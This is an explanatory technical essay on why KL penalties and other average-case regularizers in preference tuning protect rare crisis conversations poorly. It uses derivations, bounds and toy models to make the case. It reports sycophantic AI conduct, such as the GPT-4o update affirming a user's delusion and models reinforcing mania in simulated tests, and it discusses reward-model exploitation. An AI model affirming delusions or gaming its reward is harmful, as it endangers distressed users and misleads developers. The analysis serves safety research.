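# Why average-case regularizers under-protect rare crisis conversations during preference tuning

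## Preference tuning, its safeguards and the rarity of crisis conversations

Preference tuning is a stage of training in which developers adjust a language model towards replies that people or other AI models judge to be better. Because those judgements are imperfect, developers usually add a safeguard, most often a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier version of the model, and sometimes a cap on the average harm of the model's replies. Both safeguards work on averages over many conversations. Crisis conversations, in which the user shows signs of suicidal thinking, self-harm, psychosis, mania or a comparable emergency, are a very small part of those averages, and it is not obvious how much the safeguards protect them.

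In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model far more agreeable in general. Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a user who told the updated model that they felt like both a god and a prophet. The model called this "incredibly powerful" and treated the claim as real. Such agreeableness can do great harm to someone in a manic episode, even if it does little to someone planning a holiday.

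### How preference tuning works

Developers start with a model they have already trained to follow instructions, typically by having it imitate written examples. They usually keep a frozen copy as the reference model, π_ref, and the tuned model should not differ too much from it.

Next they collect preference judgements. An annotator (or an AI model standing in for one) sees a conversation x and two candidate replies, and marks the better one. Developers use these pairs to train a reward model, which gives any reply y to conversation x a score r(x, y). Training minimises

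−log σ( r(x, y_better) − r(x, y_worse) )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns the gap between two scores into a predicted probability that the annotator prefers the first reply. A gap of 0 predicts a coin toss and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. Only gaps within the same conversation count, so the scores have no natural zero.

In the optimisation step that follows, the tuned model, π, writes replies to a batch of training conversations. The reward model scores the replies, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This repeats over many batches.

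Preference tuning is vulnerable because the reward model only approximates what users need. Lambert notes that even a nearly perfect reward model at best correlates with real performance. If training optimises the score too hard, the score keeps rising while actual quality peaks and then falls, which is called over-optimisation. The model then typically gives long, confident but unhelpful replies, or repeats rare tokens (word fragments) because they happen to raise the score.

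### The KL penalty

The standard defence is to charge the model for moving away from the reference model. The usual measure of movement is the KL divergence, which for a single conversation x is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · ln[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

Suppose a user describes a delusional belief and the model has only two possible replies, one that gently questions the belief and one that affirms it. The reference model questions it 90% of the time and affirms it 10% of the time. After tuning, the split is 50–50. The divergence is then 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If tuning had swapped the two probabilities, the divergence would be 1.76 nats.

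The divergence does not measure harm. If the reference model had affirmed the delusion 90% of the time and tuning had reduced that to 50%, the divergence would again be 0.51 nats, and the improvement would be penalized exactly as much as the damage was. The penalty can therefore protect the user only to the extent that the reference model itself behaved safely in that conversation.

With the penalty included, training looks for the π that maximises

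E_x[ E_y r(x, y) − β KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)) ]

The inner average, E_y, is over the tuned model's replies to one conversation, and β sets the penalty per nat. The outer average, E_x, is over the prompt distribution, the mix of conversations that the developer trains on. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the objective the same way, with one outer average around both the reward and the penalty.

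That outer average is what matters for crisis conversations. Let p be their share of the training mix. The objective then splits into two parts:

(1 − p) · (average over ordinary conversations) + p · (average over crisis conversations)

With p = 0.0005, an illustrative value, the crisis part has one two-thousandth of the weight. The factor p multiplies both the reward and the penalty in crisis conversations.

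The KL penalty is thus an average-case regularizer, meaning a penalty or constraint on a quantity averaged over the prompt distribution. Another example is an expected-cost constraint, which requires the average harm score of the model's replies to stay below a limit.

In practice, training code samples a reply from π instead of summing over all possible replies. It compares the log-probabilities that π and π_ref assign to each token and applies a penalty of β times the difference. Developers also watch the KL curve during a run because, as Lambert says, a very large value can mean a bug or a broken model. The curve normally plots one number per batch, so it would not show in which conversations π had moved away from π_ref.

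### DPO

Many developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which rests on the same objective. For any given reward, the policy that maximises the objective has a known form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Each reply's reference probability is multiplied by exp(r/β), and dividing by Z(x) makes the results sum to one. In the two-reply example, with β = 0.05, a reward advantage of only 0.11 raises the affirming reply's probability from 10% to 50%.

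Solving this equation for the reward gives r(x, y) = β ln[ π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ] + β ln Z(x). The last term is the same for both replies in a preference pair, so it drops out of the gap between them. DPO puts what remains into the reward model's loss and trains π on the pairs directly:

−log σ( β ln[ π(y_better|x)/π_ref(y_better|x) ] − β ln[ π(y_worse|x)/π_ref(y_worse|x) ] )

The reference model and β remain, although the training code never computes a separate penalty. The average also remains, but it now runs over the preference pairs in the dataset. A dataset with few crisis pairs therefore gives them little weight, just as a prompt mix with few crisis conversations does.

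### What the penalty was for, and who still uses it

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the KL-penalized objective to work on optimal control in the 2000s. Ziegler and colleagues adopted it for language models in 2019. Lambert explains in *Lecture 10* that they chose a target divergence and used a controller to adjust β, raising it by up to 2% per step when the measured divergence was too high and lowering it when the divergence was too low. Most developers have since gone back to a small fixed β, and one open-source training codebase uses 0.05.

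Developers used the penalty throughout to stop the model from exploiting errors in the reward model and to keep it close to a starting point whose general style they already liked. They did not design it with distressed users in mind, so any protection it gives those users is incidental.

The KL penalty remains the normal choice for preference tuning. The November 2026 edition of Lambert's book calls it the most popular form of regularization, used in most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback. It is becoming less common when the reward comes from a checker that can verify a mathematical answer or run code. The model then has much less to exploit, and many developers set the penalty's weight, β, to zero. Lambert's examples are GLM-5 and the Kimi K2 and K3 models, all from Chinese developers, and TMax, a training recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, to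 which Lambert contributed. In the TMax team's tests, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final recipe omitted it.

Other teams have found the penalty useful, at least for part of training. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, compared a run at β = 0 with one in which β started at 0.005, dropped to 0.001 after 40 steps and reached zero after 80. The run without a penalty soon lost variety in its outputs and stopped improving, while the other kept getting more accurate. *GUI-Libra* (2026), on agents that operate graphical interfaces, reports that removing the penalty led to a similar collapse and made offline test scores a poorer guide to performance on live tasks.

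None of these experiments included conversations with people in distress, and they concern a different stage of training from the one that shapes a chatbot's manner. The technical report *GLM-5* (2026) describes a separate "General RL" stage that rewards empathetic, natural-sounding replies, partly with learned reward models. A reply to someone in crisis would presumably be scored in that stage. Lambert's remark about GLM-5 is from a discussion of agent training, so it is weak evidence about whether the General RL stage kept a penalty.

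If a developer sets β to zero in a chat stage, the objective no longer refers to the reference model, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* points out. Some restraint remains even without a penalty: Lambert reports a finding by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs tends to settle on solutions close to the original model. But they measured closeness as an average over the training task's inputs, so drift in a rare kind of conversation is no easier to detect from that average than from the explicit penalty.

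### How rare crisis conversations are

The most useful public figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). It gives shares of both weekly users and messages, which are easy to confuse. The last column below multiplies the user shares by 1.2 billion weekly users.

| Signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week (extrapolated) |
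|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thinking | 0.15% | 0.05% | about 1.8 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | about 840,000 |

The two shares in the first row measure slightly different things. The user share counts people whose conversations contain explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, while the message share also includes implicit signs of suicidal ideation. Some users fall into both rows, so adding the rows would count them twice. OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve, partly because such conversations are hard to detect.

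The numbers of people are uncertain because they are extrapolated from October 2025 shares and a late 2026 user count, and both the users and the models changed in between. The user count may also be too high, because people with several accounts or devices can appear in it more than once, as Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) notes. With a base of one billion, closer to the "more than one billion people" in OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), the figures would be 1.5 million and 700,000. On either base, conversations that barely affect an average involve a very large number of people every week.

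The share of messages is a better guide to training than the share of users, because the objective averages over prompts and a heavy user can supply many of them. It is still only a rough guide, since a conversation contains many messages and OpenAI does not report the share of conversations. The illustrative p = 0.0005 equals the 0.05% of messages with signs of suicidal thinking. If crisis conversations occurred at that rate, about 60% of random batches of 1,024 conversations would contain none.

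### Live traffic, training prompts and test prompts

OpenAI's percentages describe users' conversations with a deployed model, but the p in the objective describes training prompts, which developers choose, so the two can differ widely. For example, the *GLM-5* team kept the mix in its reasoning stage roughly balanced across four domains of technical problems, which is unlikely to match what any chatbot's users ask for. Its General RL stage covers writing, question answering, role-play and translation, among other tasks.

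The true p for a given model could therefore be well above 0.0005, or zero in a stage that trains only on mathematics. It may be higher at OpenAI because more than 170 clinicians supported its mental health work, and their tasks included writing ideal responses to mental health prompts. If those responses went into training, crisis conversations may be much more common in its training data than in traffic, but OpenAI does not say how common they are.

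Test prompts are different again, because evaluators pick them to be hard. For its evaluation on suicide and self-harm, OpenAI selected more than 1,000 conversations that were highly likely to draw out bad replies. The updated GPT-5 met OpenAI's standard in 91% of them, against 77% for the previous version. Multiplying the remaining 9% by the 0.05% of messages would not give a rate of harm, because the 9% comes from deliberately difficult cases, and OpenAI says that these error rates do not represent average traffic. For live traffic, OpenAI gives only a relative change, an estimated 65% fall in replies that miss its standard. Without a starting rate, readers cannot work out how many such replies remain.

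The same caution applies to outside tests. In August 2026 the independent evaluator Transluce published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations between 77 model variants and 157 simulated users, many of whom it designed as difficult edge cases. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. These rates are useful for comparing models because each model faced the same simulated users. How well they estimate the rate for real users depends on how closely the simulated users resemble the people who write to chatbots in a crisis. Transluce used anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about real mental health conversations to make its simulations more realistic, and released a dataset describing that use.

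## What a limit on average divergence guarantees in a rare conversation

Suppose a tuning run ends with an average KL divergence of at most ε nats, either because the developer enforced that limit directly or because the chosen β happened to produce it. The limit applies only to the average over the prompt distribution, so even when ε is small, the model's behavior can change very greatly on a small fraction of prompts.

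### How much divergence the average allows

Write K_crisis for the average KL over crisis conversations and K_ordinary for the average over all the others. The limit is then

(1 − p) · K_ordinary + p · K_crisis ≤ ε

KL is never negative, so the first term is at least zero. Dropping it leaves p · K_crisis ≤ ε, and dividing by p gives

K_crisis ≤ ε/p

With ε = 1 nat and p = 0.0005, the ceiling on average divergence in crisis conversations is 2,000 nats. They could reach it only if tuning left every ordinary conversation unchanged, which no real run does. But even if ordinary conversations averaged 0.9 nats, crisis conversations could still average about 200. The ceiling rises as crisis conversations get rarer. At p = 0.0001, the share of ChatGPT messages with signs of psychosis or mania, it is 10,000 nats.

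*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes an automated search for strings of up to 133 tokens that a reward model would score highly, whether or not they made sense. A model that always answered with the best string found would diverge from the chat model Llama 2 by about 1,340 nats, because Llama 2 is so unlikely to produce that string. A ceiling of 2,000 nats would therefore allow a model to answer every crisis conversation with it.

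Limiting average divergence began as a practical shortcut. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) proved that a training update cannot reduce performance if it improves a penalized estimate of performance, where the penalty depends on the largest KL divergence in any state. (For a chatbot, a state would be the conversation so far, and their KL compares successive versions of the model, not the tuned model with a fixed reference.) Limiting the KL in every state would have required too many constraints, so they limited the average instead and called this a heuristic approximation. It performed about as well as limiting the maximum in their experiments with simulated robots and Atari games. But they measured performance by total reward, and a rarely visited state has little effect on that.

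### From nats to harmful replies

A limit in nats only helps a user if it restricts how often the model replies harmfully. To connect the two, sort all possible replies to a crisis conversation into harmful ones and others. Let q be the probability that the reference model gives a harmful reply, and u the probability that the tuned model does. The divergence between these two-outcome distributions is

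kl(u, q) = u · ln(u/q) + (1 − u) · ln[ (1 − u)/(1 − q) ]

The KL over full replies is at least this large, because it splits exactly into three parts:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = kl(u, q) + u · (KL among harmful replies) + (1 − u) · (KL among other replies)

The last two parts measure how much tuning has changed the relative probabilities of replies within the harmful group and within the group of all other replies. Neither can be negative, and both are zero if tuning multiplies the probability of every harmful reply by the same factor, u/q, and scales down the probabilities of all other replies by a common factor. So kl(u, q) is the smallest divergence that can take the harmful rate from q to u, and a model can in principle achieve it.

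This is a case of the data-processing inequality. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz, 2017) describes it as the fact that transforming data cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart, and extends it to averages over many pairs of distributions. With this extension, u and q can be average rates over thousands of different crisis conversations, and the average KL still cannot be lower than kl(u, q).

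Pinsker's inequality turns a limit on KL into a limit on the change in the harmful rate. The proof in *KL Before and After Mixing* (2026) starts from the two-outcome formula. Hold q fixed and let u vary. The divergence is zero at u = q, where its slope is also zero, and its second derivative is 1/[u(1 − u)]. Since u(1 − u) is never more than 1/4, the second derivative is never less than 4. A curve that starts flat at zero and bends upwards at least that sharply must lie on or above 2(u − q)². Rearranging gives

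|u − q| ≤ √(KL/2)

Pinsker's inequality gives no useful limit once the KL reaches 2 nats, because its right-hand side is then at least 1 and two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. If a developer knows only that the KL in crisis conversations is at most ε/p, the inequality therefore guarantees nothing when ε/p is 2 or more. With ε = 1 nat, that includes any type of conversation that makes up half of the training mix or less. A share of 0.0005 is far below that threshold.

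Pinsker's inequality is fairly loose, but neither of two sharper alternatives makes a difference at 2,000 nats. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality limits the change to √(1 − e^(−KL)), which *On f-Divergences* (2018) shows to be the tighter of the two above about 1.594 nats. At 2 nats it still allows a change of 93 percentage points. The two-outcome formula does better when q is known. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) treats Pinsker's inequality as a relaxation of that formula, which can be much tighter at low rates. If the reference model replies harmfully 1% of the time, the formula allows that rate to rise to about 58% at 2 nats, and to 100% at ln(1/0.01), or 4.6 nats.

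A developer can't realistically solve the problem by tightening the overall limit either. To guarantee that harmful replies in crisis conversations rise from 1% to no more than 5%, the developer would have to keep the KL there below 0.041 nats. At p = 0.0005, that requires an overall average of at most 0.00002 nats, which would leave almost no room for tuning. In one experiment in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) aimed for 8 nats on continuations only 24 tokens long.

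### The cost of a near-total reversal

The ceiling of 2,000 nats might suggest that a crisis conversation has to change enormously before anyone should worry. In fact a disastrous change needs very little. Suppose harmful replies in crisis conversations rise from 1% to 90%. The least possible KL is

0.9 · ln(0.9/0.01) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.99)
= 0.9 · 4.500 + 0.1 · (−2.293)
= 4.050 − 0.229
= 3.82 nats

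Multiplying by p = 0.0005 shows that the reversal adds 0.0019 nats to the overall average. If the developer had set a limit of 1 nat, the reversal would use about 0.2% of it.

The table repeats the calculation for other changes.

| Harmful replies in crisis conversations | Least KL in those conversations | Added to the overall average |
|---|---|---|
| from 1% to 5% | 0.041 nats | 0.00002 nats |
| from 1% to 50% | 1.6 nats | 0.0008 nats |
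| from 1% to 90% | 3.8 nats | 0.0019 nats |
| from one in a million to 90% | 12.1 nats | 0.0061 nats |

A safer reference model, the seemingly obvious remedy, increases the divergence needed for the reversal only logarithmically. In the last row, the reference model is ten thousand times less likely to reply harmfully. This roughly triples the divergence needed, which still adds very little to the average.

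These figures are minimums. Real tuning also changes wording, length and tone, so the KL in crisis conversations would probably be higher than 3.8 nats after such a reversal. But it would have to be far higher to be noticeable in the overall average, since adding even 0.1 nats to that average would take 200 nats in the crisis conversations.

Some training code also averages over tokens, which makes a large change in one reply even harder to detect. The KL for a whole reply is the sum of its token-level divergences (*A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025). *Pixelis* (2026) targets a token-level KL of 0.15 nats for a model that reasons over images, which would add up to 45 nats over a 300-token reply. A reversal with a KL of 3.8 nats would average only 0.013 nats per token over such a reply, so it would fit within that target even if every conversation in the batch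 were a crisis conversation.

A reversal can add this little to the KL because a few early tokens may determine the rest of a reply. If the tuned model opens by affirming a delusion, the reference model might well continue the same way from that opening, and the remaining tokens would then add almost nothing to the KL. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) found a similar concentration in models trained to solve mathematics problems. After reinforcement learning, more than 83% of token positions had barely changed under one training method, and more than 98% under another. These measurements show that a low average over tokens can coexist with important changes at a few positions, though they do not involve distressed users.

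### Controllers and dashboards

The adaptive controller that Ziegler and colleagues used might look like a safeguard against this, since it strengthens the penalty when the model drifts too far. They introduced it for a more ordinary reason. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended up at quite different KL values, which made them hard to compare. The controller adjusts β after each step t so that the runs end up near the same target:

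e_t = (measured KL − target KL) / target KL, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

β_(t+1) = β_t · (1 + 0.1 · e_t)

With a target of 8 nats, a measured KL of 10 gives a relative error of 0.25. The controller caps this at 0.2, so β rises by 2%. A measured KL of 7.6 gives an error of −0.05, so β falls by 0.5%.

Now suppose the average is exactly on target, at 8 nats, when replies in crisis conversations go from 1% to 90% harmful. The average rises to 8.0019 nats, which is an error of 0.00024. β then rises by 0.0024%, for example from 0.05 to 0.0500012. If the average stayed above the target, β would keep rising, but by the same amount for every conversation. A reduction of 0.0019 nats in the ordinary conversations would be enough to bring the average back to 8, even if the crisis replies stayed as harmful.

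Even this tiny response assumes that the controller measures the average exactly, when in practice it estimates the average from samples. The style experiments of Ziegler and colleagues used batches of 1,024, as does the example configuration in verl's *Config Explanation*, the documentation for an open-source training library. At p = 0.0005, most such batches contain no crisis conversation. When one does, a harmful reply contributes a log-ratio of ln(0.9/0.01), or 4.5 nats, which raises the batch average by 0.0044. If the log-ratios of individual replies had a standard deviation of 3 nats (an assumed figure), chance alone would move the batch average by about 0.09 nats, roughly twenty times as much. The noise may well be worse, because log-ratios can be very large on rare samples, as *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) points out.

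Hugging Face, which maintains the widely used TRL training library, has removed its version of the controller, according to Lambert. PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController* still implements the 2019 design. Newer controllers are more elaborate but have the same limitation. The one in *Pixelis* also accounts for the accumulated error and its rate of change, but it first smooths the KL over successive steps, which would flatten a brief spike still further. Chai's *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs* proposes a controller for DPO with two feedback loops. One temporarily raises β on batches where the model is uncertain, and the other follows a smoothed KL. Neither loop distinguishes between kinds of conversation within a batch.

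A person watching the KL curve has no more information than the controller, and sometimes less. The *GRPO Trainer* in Hugging Face's TRL (GRPO is a common reinforcement learning method) records the average KL only when β is above zero, and the default is zero. The trainer logs the shortest and longest reply lengths as well as the mean, and it could do the same for KL, but a maximum KL would mostly pick out noisy samples. A separate KL curve for crisis conversations would be far more informative, if the developer could identify those conversations and had enough of them to measure.

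### Rare conversations and rare replies

Even when the conversation itself is not rare, a harmful reply can be rare within it. The average KL does not reveal the harm in either case, but the consequences for users are very different.

Two tuned models can have similar average KL divergence from the reference model but very different rates of harmful replies to people in crisis. Model A replies exactly like the reference model except in crisis conversations, where the chance of a harmful reply rises from 1% to 90%. Model B changes a little in every conversation, including crises, and its chance of a harmful reply rises from one in a million to one in 2,000. The average KL is at least 0.0019 nats for model A and at least 0.0026 nats for model B, so the two would be practically indistinguishable on a KL curve.

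Measuring KL separately in crisis conversations would reveal the change in model A, whose divergence there is at least 3.8 nats, but not the change in model B, whose divergence could be 0.0026 nats in every conversation. A limit on each conversation's divergence would have to be extremely tight to prevent a change like model B's.

Kwa and colleagues proved that a model can earn arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL, while being no more useful than the reference model, if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme overestimates are not especially rare. The model does this by occasionally giving a wildly overrated reply. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart". The reward models they tested appeared to be light-tailed, and they do not think training would necessarily find such a solution even with heavy-tailed errors.

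### Permission is not prediction

The ε/p bound gives the largest divergence in crisis conversations that a given average permits, so the 2,000 nats is an upper limit and not a forecast. Harmful replies become more common only if something in training pushes the model towards them, such as a reward model that scores agreement higher, or a habit that the model picks up in ordinary conversations and carries over. The penalty also applies within each crisis conversation, at the same β per nat as elsewhere, so whether training produces a large shift there depends on how the reward compares with that penalty.

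The bound also applies equally to improvements and harms. A run that cut harmful replies in crisis conversations from 90% to 1% would need a divergence of at least 2.2 nats in those conversations, but would add only about 0.001 nats to the average. The KL curve would look almost the same whether a run produced that improvement, produced the reversal, or left crisis replies unchanged.

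## Whether rarity itself weakens the penalty

If the model can treat every conversation separately, rarity does not weaken the KL penalty's protection of crisis conversations. Training weighs the penalty against the reward within each conversation, and p multiplies both, so p has no effect on where training ends up. The ε/p ceiling does rise as crisis conversations become rarer, but that alone does not show that the penalty protects them less than common ones.

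### Why frequency cancels

Let ρ(x) be the share of conversation x in the training mix. The objective is then a sum over conversations:

Σ_x ρ(x) · [ Σ_y π(y|x) · r(x, y) − β Σ_y π(y|x) · ln( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Suppose the model is tabular, meaning that it stores separate reply probabilities for each conversation and can change them without affecting any other conversation. The probabilities for each conversation must sum to one, and a Lagrange multiplier λ_x enforces this. At the optimum, the derivative with respect to π(y|x) is zero:

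ρ(x) · [ r(x, y) − β ln( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) − β ] − λ_x = 0

Dividing by ρ(x) and rearranging gives

ln( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) = r(x, y)/β − 1 − λ_x/( β ρ(x) )

The share ρ(x) now appears only in the last term, which is the same for every reply to x. That term simply takes whatever value makes the probabilities sum to one, so the optimum is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

This is the formula behind DPO, and it does not contain ρ(x). In *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019) use the same steps to derive a reinforcement learning method, which they tested on simulated characters. The frequency of a state is also absorbed into the normalising constant in their derivation.

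For example, suppose the reference model replies harmfully to a crisis conversation 1% of the time, the reward model scores harmful replies 4 points above the others, and β = 1. Tuning multiplies the odds of a harmful reply by e⁴, or about 55. The odds rise from 0.0101 to 0.55, which is a probability of about 36%. This probability is the same whether such conversations make up half of the training mix or one ten-millionth of it.

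Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this optimum to study agreement with users' false beliefs. For any behavior that a reply either shows or does not show, they derive the change in its rate:

change = q · (1 − q) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z(x)

Here q is the reference rate, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) over replies with and without the behavior. In the example this gives 0.0099 · 53.6 / 1.54, or about 35 percentage points. The factor q(1 − q) is tiny when the reference model almost never shows the behavior, so the same reward advantage would raise a reference rate of one in a million to only about 55 in a million.

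The objection therefore implies much more protection than the ε/p ceiling does. The shift from 1% to 36% has a KL of about 1 nat, while the ceiling is 2,000 nats. More generally, the tuned model could always have kept its reference behavior, so tuning favors a divergence only if it raises the reward by at least β times the KL. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, use this to prove that the average KL is at most 2R/β when all reward scores lie between −R and R. For a tabular model, the same argument applies to each conversation separately, however rare it is.

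### A fixed budget gives the same form

Some methods set a hard limit ε on the average KL instead of choosing β. Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation*, do this because reward and KL are on arbitrary relative scales, which makes a good multiplier hard to guess. The limit gets its own Lagrange multiplier, η, which takes the place of β in the derivation. The optimum is again π_ref · exp(r/η), normalised, with a single η for all conversations. In the notation used here, η is the value that minimises

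g(η) = η ε + η · E_x ln[ E_{y∼π_ref} exp( r(x, y)/η ) ]

Frequency has an indirect effect under a budget. Because E_x is an average over the training mix, ordinary conversations largely determine the penalty η that applies in a crisis. Suppose they use up a budget of 0.1 nats at η = 1. The crisis conversations in the example are too rare to change η noticeably, so their harmful rate reaches 36%. If every conversation in the mix were like them, the same budget would raise η to about 1.9 and limit the harmful rate to about 8%.

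A separate limit on each conversation would give each conversation its own multiplier. Peng and colleagues begin their derivation with such a limit but, like Schulman and colleagues before them, relax it to an average for practical reasons.

### Conversations share parameters

The closed-form optimum is an idealisation. Shapira and colleagues note that practical algorithms approximate it when run close to convergence on a sufficiently expressive model. But Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) stress in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that language models are far from tabular. These models have far fewer parameters than there are combinations of conversation and reply, so an update that makes a model more agreeable about holiday plans can also change how it replies to a delusion.

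Rewriting the objective shows why this matters. For any π, the bracket for conversation x equals

β ln Z(x) − β KL( π(·|x) ‖ π*(·|x) )

The first term does not depend on π, so training minimises the average divergence from π*, weighted by ρ(x). A tabular model can bring that divergence to zero everywhere, so the weights don't matter. A model with shared parameters usually has to fit some conversations less well than others, and the weights then push it towards fitting the common ones better.

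A toy model with one parameter makes the effect concrete. Let θ start at 0 and control how readily the model agrees with users. In ordinary conversations, raising θ adds θ to the reward and produces a KL of θ²/2. In crisis conversations it adds no reward, and the KL is 100 times as large, because agreeing with a delusion departs much further from the reference model's habits. With β = 1 and p = 0.001, the objective is

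0.999 · (θ − θ²/2) − 0.001 · 100θ²/2

The maximum is at θ = 0.999/1.099, or about 0.91. At that value, the KL is about 41 nats in crisis conversations but averages only 0.45 nats overall. If only crisis conversations counted, the best θ would be 0.

| Share of crisis conversations | Best θ | KL in crisis conversations | Average KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.08 | 0.34 nats | 0.04 nats |
| 1% | 0.50 | 12 nats | 0.25 nats |
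| 0.1% | 0.91 | 41 nats | 0.45 nats |
| 0.05% | 0.95 | 45 nats | 0.48 nats |
| almost zero | 1.00 | 50 nats | 0.50 nats |

Here rarity clearly weakens the penalty, but the effect levels off near 50 nats, while the ε/p ceiling keeps growing. Most of the change happens around a share of 1%, where the hundredfold sensitivity of crisis conversations roughly offsets their rarity. Below that share, making them even rarer does little further damage.

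Even a reward model that scored crisis replies correctly would have limited influence on θ. Suppose each unit increase in θ lowered reward by 50 points in crisis conversations and raised it by 1 point in ordinary ones. At p = 0.001, the best θ would fall only to 0.86 and the crisis KL to 37 nats.

The quadratic KL comes from a general approximation. Gopalan and colleagues show that, for small changes in the parameters, the average KL is about ½ (θ − θ₀)ᵀ F (θ − θ₀), where θ₀ is the reference model's parameters and the matrix F measures how sensitive reply probabilities are to each parameter, averaged over prompts. The approximation is reliable only near the reference model, so the 41 nats are not a forecast. The factor of 100 is invented, and nobody seems to have published its real value for crisis conversations. KL also does not measure harm, so some of the change could be harmless.

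A defender of the original objection can reply that real models have billions of parameters, not one. If a second parameter φ affects only crisis conversations, and the KL there is (10θ + φ)²/2, the optimum is θ = 1 and φ = −10, which makes the crisis KL exactly zero for any p above zero. With enough capacity, the model can learn to be agreeable about hotels and still reply to a delusion as the reference model would.

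But it may not learn this within the training run, because the gradient for φ contains the factor p. With plain gradient ascent, p = 0.001 and a step size of 0.1, θ comes within 1% of 0.91 in about 40 steps. By then the crisis KL has risen to about 40 nats, and it takes roughly another 3,800 steps to halve. Optimisers that rescale the step for each parameter, which are standard for language models, would probably shorten the delay. So if training stops early, rarity can matter even when it does not affect the optimum.

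DPO can go wrong in a similar way. Gopalan and colleagues prove that it fits the true reward as closely as the model's parameters allow, with each comparison weighted by how often it occurs in the data. In their example, one prompt has three replies with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the reference model gives all three equal probability. The model being tuned has a single parameter, so it can raise the first reply's probability only by lowering the second's. If most preference pairs compare the first reply with the third, DPO raises the probability of the first and lowers that of the second, which is the best reply. If most pairs compare the first with the second, DPO gets the order right. Even with unlimited, noise-free data, the mix of comparisons alone can determine whether tuning helps or harms.

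They also trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on general chat preferences and tested it on exam questions. Overall accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1%, but accuracy fell from 38.1% to 32.6% in history and from 27.3% to 23.6% in law. This is only indirect evidence about crisis replies, since the test measured knowledge and the paper does not link the losses to how rare each subject was in training.

### Too few crisis conversations in a run

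Each update uses one batch. At p = 0.0005, the chance that a batch of 512 prompts contains no crisis conversation is 0.9995⁵¹², or about 77%. A run of 1,000 such batches would include about 256 crisis conversations. If the model wrote eight replies to each and replied harmfully 1% of the time, the reward model would score only about 20 harmful crisis replies in the whole run.

Random sampling becomes a problem when conversations share parameters, because each ordinary batch can shift crisis replies, and no penalty applies to that shift until a crisis conversation is sampled again. In a tabular model, sampling would not endanger users, because a conversation that was never sampled would keep its reference probabilities. That would even protect it from a faulty reward. Random sampling also does not bias the objective, since the batch gradients average out to the correct gradient.

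A small number of crisis conversations is also a poor sample of all the forms a crisis can take. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* gives a bound for this kind of error. For a fixed model, rewards between 0 and 1, and log-ratios limited to ±τ, the average objective over n random prompts differs from its true value by at most

(1 + 2βτ) · √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

with probability 1 − δ. With β = 0.05, τ = 10 and δ = 0.05, the margin for 100,000 prompts is about 0.009. About 50 of those prompts would be crisis conversations, and for them alone the margin is about 0.38, more than a third of the whole reward scale. Sampling more replies to the same prompts does not reduce this error, as the paper points out. A developer would need more crisis conversations.

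### Conversations and replies missing from the data

Frequency cancels only after dividing by ρ(x), which is impossible if a conversation never occurs in training. *Convex-Concave Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes in a similar derivation that at a state with zero frequency, neither the objective nor the KL constraint depends on the policy, so the derivation keeps the old policy there. A tabular model would also keep the old policy, but a neural network's replies in that state can change with every update, and the penalty does not prevent this.

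DPO has a further weakness because its training data contains fixed replies as well as fixed prompts. Song and colleagues prove that a model can fit its preference data closely and still have an infinite KL divergence from the reference model. Their construction uses three replies, one of which the reference model never gives. Suppose the reference model gives the other two 50% each and they have equal true rewards. With β = 0.05, a model that underestimates both rewards by 0.01 gives each a probability of 0.5 · e^(−0.2), or 41%. That leaves 18% for the reply the reference model never gives. The DPO loss is unaffected because it depends only on the difference between the rewards of the other two replies, which is still correct.

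Gopalan and colleagues question whether DPO training would reach such a solution. A real language model also gives every string nonzero probability, so the KL would be finite, though possibly very large. The result shows that a guarantee is missing, but experiments are needed to measure how much drift occurs in practice.

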